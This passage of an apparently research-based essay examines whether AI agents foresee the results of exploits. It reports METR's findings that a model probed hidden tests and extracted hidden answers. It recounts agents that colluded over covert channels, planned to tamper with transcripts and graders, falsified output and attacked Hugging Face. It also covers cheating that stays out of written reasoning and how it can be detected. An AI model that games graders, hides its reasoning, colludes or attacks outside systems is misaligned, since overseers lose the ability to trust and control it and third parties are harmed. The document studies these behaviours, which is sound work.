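| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several of the long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain.

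METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard set-up. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to get information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The models in *ImpossibleBench* could hardly cheat once the tests were hidden, whereas Sol went looking for the hidden tests. This is the clearest case so far of an agent investigating its grader to get information it lacked. METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment.

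The gap between 11 and 270 hours can't serve as a measure of Sol's foresight, however. It reflects how often Sol tried to cheat and on which tasks, and METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect this. Nor do the figures show how many attempts Sol needed before an exploit worked. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review led to no changes in its conclusions.)

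### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest body of evidence comes from an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a collection of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through one particular weakness and prove its success by submitting a secret string called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

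METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files to reconstruct what the agents did. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

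Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the targets cannot be broken into using the intended weakness. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags for full marks.

The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had got the flag. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents spent the next few days looking for ways to deceive the grader they expected. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks, because they thought the grader would disqualify any agent that had seen its flag too early.

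The agents' inference was reasonable, but their prediction was wrong, and they couldn't find that out while they held back their submissions. An agent with an impossible task would have lost nothing by submitting the flag at the end of its run, and perhaps some would have done so. METR didn't look closely at what agents finally submitted, and many of the runs stopped abruptly on 12 July.

As part of a huge effort to understand the grader, one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. METR sorts these into three approaches: replacing the targets with easier ones, tampering with the transcripts and tampering with the grading itself. The agent considered whether each approach could make a flag look legitimate and whether it could hide that an agent had already seen its flag. METR concludes that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work, and that the agents mainly hoped to find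 out how the grader worked. According to Small (2026) in Entrepreneur, OpenAI said the models were trying to cheat by searching for answers online. METR's account fits the transcripts better, since many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

The agents also adapted, switching approaches when they got stuck. Hundreds of them changed course within hours when another agent found a way into Hugging Face. But they did not succeed at the first attempt, and by 13 July they had found no general way to deceive the grader they imagined. Their limited progress came largely from experiments, some of which ruined the task of the agent that ran them. Agents with little of their budget left sometimes volunteered to run such experiments, or gave in to pressure from others, so that the group could learn from their failure. Having only one try at a route is much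 less of an obstacle if a thousand agents share their results.

This also means that most of the attackers needed little foresight of their own, because they could rely on predictions that a few others had made. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack soon joined it. METR found that they joined because they believed the research would be useful and tended to help their peers.

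### What the attackers knew and misjudged

The agents seem to have known that they were attacking a real company. METR reports that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They asked for access to private datasets, received it in a few cases, and commented on a server name that identified the server as part of Hugging Face's live systems. If they had thought the target was a simulated part of the exercise, they would have had little reason to consider the attack out of scope.

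The agents were less good at predicting what their actions would lead to. The agent that handed out assignments hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, though it considered this unlikely. It apparently lost interest after the agents it sent to look found no connection. When Hugging Face cut off the agents' access, one of them got an error message, guessed that heavy use had overloaded the service, and decided to wait until it recovered.

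On 4 July, before the attack, earlier agents used OpenAI's internal software repository so heavily that it stopped working. This set off a security investigation, and OpenAI then replaced the repository, which erased the messages the agents had left there. It is unclear whether any agent foresaw these side effects, but the agents lost their means of communication until a new group rediscovered it a few days later.

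A correct prediction didn't always change what an agent did. Several agents realised that they could edit the logs on their own machines and correctly concluded that the grader wouldn't rely on those logs. At least one deleted its files anyway, in case it helped.

The evidence of foresight is therefore mixed. The agents predicted the results of various options, investigated the grader and adapted, and their exploits were too specific to this test for training to have rewarded them. But training may have rewarded a general habit of cheating or of leaving messages, since OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. METR's investigators did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. They spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers. They warn that it often made mistakes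 and may have described the agents too charitably.

### Exploits that the written reasoning does not mention

Much of this evidence is text that models wrote while they worked. To use it, we have to assume that the text reflects whatever produced their actions.

There is some evidence that a model's written reasoning reflects the strategy it uses. In 2025, METR built a program to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's earlier requests to o3. METR then read the 15 cases the program had rated most suspicious and ten others. In each case, o3's reasoning closely matched the strategy it had described in its output. In later work, METR (2025) found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always revealed that it was using the clue.

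Easy exploits, by contrast, may not show up in a model's written reasoning. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, trained small models on mathematics problems in which the problem's ID number was secretly the answer. The models learned to use it, but their written reasoning looked like an ordinary solution attempt. In one example, a model reached a wrong result, appeared to correct itself, and gave the number in the ID. In a variant where the grader accepted any negative number, models reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer.

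Wang and colleagues detected this by cutting the reasoning short and forcing the model to answer. A model that already has the answer can get the reward almost immediately, while one that is solving the problem needs most of its reasoning first. On a scale where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms, their method scored close to 1 in one set of mathematics experiments, while a larger model that read the full reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. On programming problems, their method scored 0.6 and the larger model less than 0.1, although the prompt had told the models being tested to say if they used the leaked solution.

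Wang and colleagues trained these models to exploit a flaw that was always in the same place, so the results don't show how often leading models hide an exploit. They do show that we can't conclude a model failed to predict an exploit's result just because its written reasoning doesn't mention the exploit. The written reasoning looks the same whether the model learned the exploit as a habit that needs no prediction or made a prediction it didn't write down.

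A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Zhong and colleagues describe a run where Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop a program from using some outdated settings, but the altered test could be passed only if one of those settings took priority. In its reasoning, the model justified giving the setting priority as a way to keep the program compatible with older versions, and another model checking for cheating accepted the explanation. It isn't clear whether Opus 4.1 invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Models checking for cheating in this way caught 86–89% of cases on the short problems but only 42–65% on the larger ones.

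Developers can make exploits harder to detect by penalising models for reasoning about them. In an OpenAI experiment that *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* summarises, a model penalised in this way stopped writing about exploits but used them only slightly less often. METR therefore credits OpenAI for refraining from such training, and says it could become more worried about future models if they misbehaved much less visibly.

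The July transcripts are useful here because the agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, though they tried hard to falsify the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contain small tests in which the recorded output was false. Some agents seem to have assumed that no grader would see their reasoning, although a grader with access to the full transcript would have. This mistake makes what they wrote about their plans more believable.

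## How well current AI systems predict consequences in the world

An agent's exploits are only indirect evidence of what it can predict, because an agent that understands its grader perfectly may still choose to do the task as intended. Researchers have also tested prediction directly by asking language models what will happen and comparing their answers with what happened.

These tests cover outcomes ranging from the next screen of a program to the growth of cells in a dish. To foresee an exploit, an agent has to predict the results of its own actions, but the tests of outcomes furthest from the computer mostly measure other abilities, such as forecasting events that the agent's actions don't affect.

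### Software and websites

In the simplest test, a model gets the current state of a screen and an action, then picks which of two states came next. *R-WoM* (2025) describes a version for agents that operate a computer, with both states taken from the same record of a past task. The wrong option was the state worded most similarly to the true one. Models chose correctly more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

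This is easier than planning because it involves only one step and the correct answer is among the choices. If errors are independent, an agent with 75% accuracy per step would predict five steps in a row correctly only 24% of the time.

The decoy also comes from another moment in the same task, so a model may choose correctly just by recognising which screen fits that stage. An agent deciding what to do must instead tell apart the results of the different actions open to it. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a test of this ability in which the model describes the next state of a web page, and the test checks whether the description matches the true result or the result of another action available at the same point.

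Developers now train models specifically to predict the consequences of actions. The model in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) predicts what an agent will observe next in seven settings, including web searches, command lines and Android phones. On a command line, each command can change things that the screen doesn't show, so a wrong prediction about one command may lead to wrong predictions about later ones.

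*RLVR-World* (2025) shows how an agent can use these predictions. One model proposes several actions on a website, a second predicts the result of each, and a third scores the predicted results against the goal. The agent takes the action with the highest score. The agent performed significantly better when the researchers had trained the second model by reinforcement learning, which suggests that poor predictions had limited its performance. If the third model scored results by the reward they would earn, the same procedure would search for exploits.

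### Agents' predictions of their own success

An agent deciding whether to interfere with its grader has to estimate its chance of success. Current agents tend to overestimate their chances on ordinary tasks.

*Blind Spots* (2026) gave models descriptions of command-line tasks and asked them to estimate their chances of success before acting. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2's average estimate was 13 percentage points above its true success rate, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B's was 38 points above. On the harder benchmark, the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points because the models lowered their estimates by less than their performance fell.

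Agents' estimates of their own success can be even less accurate after they finish the work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewing its finished attempts estimated its success rate at 77%, when the actual rate was 22%. Adversarial prompting reduced this kind of overconfidence but did not eliminate it.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found that every model they tested was overconfident. Most were still better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but they decided badly because those estimates were too high.

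The warehouse agent could make the same mistake about interference. If the true chance were 0.80, an estimate 13 points too high, like GLM-5.2's, would be 0.93, which is above the threshold of 0.875.

However, these studies measured confidence about assigned tasks, and an agent that overrates its honest work has less reason to cheat. If an agent can solve a task honestly 40% of the time but believes the figure is 60%, it will reject a shortcut that it correctly expects to work half the time. We therefore can't tell from overconfidence on ordinary tasks whether an agent will cheat too often or too rarely.

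Barkan and colleagues found that some models became less overconfident and made significantly better decisions after they had experienced failures, while others didn't.

### The results of experiments

AI agents now run machine-learning experiments by themselves, and each experiment produces a score that researchers can compare with a prediction. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. They started with a middling solution to each problem and had three language models propose changes and carry them out. In half of the prompts they asked for a change that would improve the score, and in the other half for one that would worsen it.

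Five models, all current in October 2026, then predicted the new score. Their input was the task, the existing code and its score, the idea, and the code edits. In the results below, R² is 1 if predictions line up perfectly with outcomes and 0 if the two are unrelated. A slope below 1 means a model underestimates large changes.

| Model | R² | Slope | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
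| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% |

The models were better at predicting whether a change would help than how much it would help. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. An agent that underestimated a shortcut by this much would reject it in favour of honest work that it correctly expected to gain 1.5, even though the shortcut would gain 2.

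Performance also varied a lot between problems. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one problem and 0.02 on another, so a model's success on one problem did not reliably predict its success on others. More reasoning helped the three strongest models and raised the R² of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49.

This experiment comes close to testing how well a system predicts the effects of its own actions, since three of the five models had proposed and implemented some of the changes. Those three were no more optimistic about their own ideas than the other models were. But each prediction started from the measured score of the existing code, so errors could not build up from one change to the next.

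Even a perfect understanding of an idea would leave some error in predicting its effect. *TasteVal* (2026), which also tests predictions of experimental scores, points out that a programmer can implement the same description in correct but slightly different ways, and that the same program can give different scores. This variation probably explains only a small part of the error that Bansal and colleagues found. When they had two models each implement the same 66 ideas, 58 had nearly the same effect both times.

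Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested predictions of training runs that were already under way. Each forecaster saw the first fifth of a run, plus its settings, description and code, and predicted its results at eight later points. The researchers compared 11 language models with 8 other methods on 682 real runs. Their skill score is 0 for repeating the last value seen and 1 for a perfect forecast.

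GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66 at predicting the smooth curves that show how a model's error falls during training, while a curve-fitting program with no information about the experiment scored 0.62. The gap was larger on the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, where the best language model scored 0.43 and the best curve fitter in the main comparison scored 0.13. About a third of that advantage came from reading about the experiment. Claude Opus 5 scored only 0.31 on runs by members of the public, which often had sparse logs.

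Most of these forecasts were about other people's runs. A smaller test in the same paper is more relevant to foresight. Zhao and colleagues trained some runs themselves, with a code change that took effect only after the visible part of the curve, so the curve gave no hint of what the change would do. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed in it. Picking whichever run was ahead at the end of the visible curve gave the right order for only 46% of pairs.

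The strongest models can predict the effects of some interventions before any evidence of those effects appears. However, the test covers only one set of runs, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of similar interventions.

Language models typically seem to make the opposite error about experiments on people. Bansal and colleagues cite earlier work in which models overestimated effect sizes in social-science experiments. An agent therefore can't correct its predictions just by scaling them all up. It would have to know whether it tends to overestimate or underestimate the kind of effect it is predicting.

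### Persuading people

Some unintended routes depend on how a person reacts, as with the supervisor who sees forty open recounts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems can change people's minds. Its four experiments involved 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, and the AI systems ranged from ChatGPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6.

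In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. The baseline was a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. The table gives the shift in percentage points relative to that baseline.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
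| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, prepared in advance, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them.

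In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence relative to the baseline, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

The effects faded. Among participants who rated the policies again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers detectably affected a new decision about donating.

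These experiments measure the effect of the AI's actions, not whether it could have predicted that effect. The researchers told the AI which strategy to use, based on earlier research into what works. In the policy conversations, this meant providing a lot of information. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An AI can win without knowing how any particular listener will respond, by supplying more claims than a person could type.

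The warehouse agent might therefore be able to persuade its supervisor that forty recounts are routine, but be unable to estimate how likely it is to succeed. It would need that estimate to decide whether the attempt is worth the risk of being switched off.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The donation experiment isn't a clean test of this prediction, because many people want to give to charity, but it does weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that trained people are already close to the limit in this area. The researchers also estimated the effect of each debater and member of the public separately in the policy conversations, and none of the 318 estimates exceeded the AI's.

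### Forecasting events

Forecasting tournaments usually ask about events that the forecaster can't influence. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

AI systems have quickly become better at forecasting. In autumn 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, did better, scoring 0.081. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the same benchmark, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have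 likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems finished second and fifth. Over about four months, hundreds of entrants had made predictions about matters such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* points out that the people who enter these competitions aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, likens such tournament results to exhibition matches.

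Metaculus also compares AI systems with its professional forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every individual bot in the summer.

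Narayanan and Kapoor's matching prediction about forecasting has held so far. The bots' scores are consistent with people and machines both approaching a limit set by chance, but also with bots being about to overtake people. The next few seasons will be more informative.

The claim of parity on ForecastBench is less certain. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that the benchmark's human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. It also points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prediction-market prices in its prompts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer.

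*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum analysis, examined how much forecasters improve on market prices they have seen. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did reliably better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, but would have scored 70.9 by copying it. On this scale, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

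The best forecasting systems do much more research than baseline models, but much of what they find is the work of other people who have studied the same question. An agent in a warehouse has no market price to consult when predicting whether forty recounts would empty the error report.

Predicting the consequences of an action also differs from ordinary forecasting, which estimates whether something will happen. A conditional forecast estimates how likely it is if something else happens, and a causal forecast estimates what difference an action would make. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions in late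 2026.

A confounder, like the quiet nights in the warehouse logs, can make even a good conditional forecast mislead an agent about what its action would cause. The institute is measuring causal forecasts with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

### Good averages and rare actions

A system can have an excellent average score on forecasting questions and still predict a rare exploit badly, because most of those questions are easy or ordinary. For instance, half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, so their outcomes are nearly certain before anyone makes a forecast.

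Predictions about experiments have the same weakness. In *MLE-World* (2026), researchers trained a model to predict the result of running a machine-learning program. General statistics about a task were enough to predict many of the scores. Failures were harder to predict because changing one line of code can produce a different error, so the record of a similar program rarely showed why a new one would fail. Zhao and colleagues also found that no method reliably identified failing runs in advance, even though some forecast ordinary runs well.

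Suppose the warehouse agent considers 1,000 unusual plans, 10 of which would increase its reward. If it assigns every plan a 1% chance of doing so, its Brier score is about 0.01, far better than the superforecasters' 0.081 on their harder questions, but these identical forecasts don't help it choose between the plans.

Now suppose the agent can recognise 95% of the working plans and 95% of the worthless ones. On average, it will pick 9.5 working plans and 49.5 worthless ones, so a plan it picks has only a 16% chance of working. Interference is worthwhile only if that chance is above 87.5%, which would require the agent to mistake no more than about one in 730 worthless plans for a working one. If it could freely test the plans it picked, it would find one that works after about six tries.

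Small errors in estimated probability matter more when the possible reward is large. Suppose a plan would earn 90 if it worked and nothing if it failed, while honest work earns 0.9. The plan is worth trying if its chance of success is above 1%. An agent that estimates the chance at 2% when it is really 0.5% will try the plan expecting to earn 1.8, but will earn 0.45 on average. This mistake adds only about 0.0002 to its expected Brier score on that question, too little to detect with a benchmark.

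The agent may also be considering an action that no benchmark includes. Researchers can score a prediction only after someone has tried the action, and they mostly choose sensible actions. Zhao and colleagues collected runs that somebody had thought worth training. Bansal and colleagues asked for changes that would worsen the score, but these still had to be plausible proposals. Assuming that gains follow a bell curve, they calculate that the idea Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the best idea's gain. An exploit that raises the score far above any honest result would not fit that curve.

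Checking forecasts of rare events also takes many cases. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of math problems, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the forecasts that underestimated AI. But an event with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so one surprise isn't enough to conclude that the forecasters were wrong.

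### Work in a laboratory

For physical work, the best available evidence measures how much AI helps people rather than how well it predicts consequences. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet.

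Four people in the group with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the group without it (6.6%). On the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results across all five tasks, they estimated that AI would make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so they couldn't rule out that AI made no difference or made success less likely.

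A model may predict accurately and still fail to help a novice who asks the wrong question or handles the equipment badly. It can also help by repeating standard instructions, without predicting anything about the specific case. The participants' chat records are somewhat better evidence of how well the models predict. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes when they had to work out which DNA fragments and materials a cloning task needed. Participants with AI requested their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones.

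For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without it, although this didn't lead to more people finishing the core tasks. The models' advice might have got worse as the work went on, but so few people finished that the trial couldn't have detected a modest benefit at the end.

Participants could attempt each laboratory task as many times as they liked, but only 9 of the 153 completed the core tasks in eight weeks. A software agent, by contrast, can repeat a failed command within seconds.
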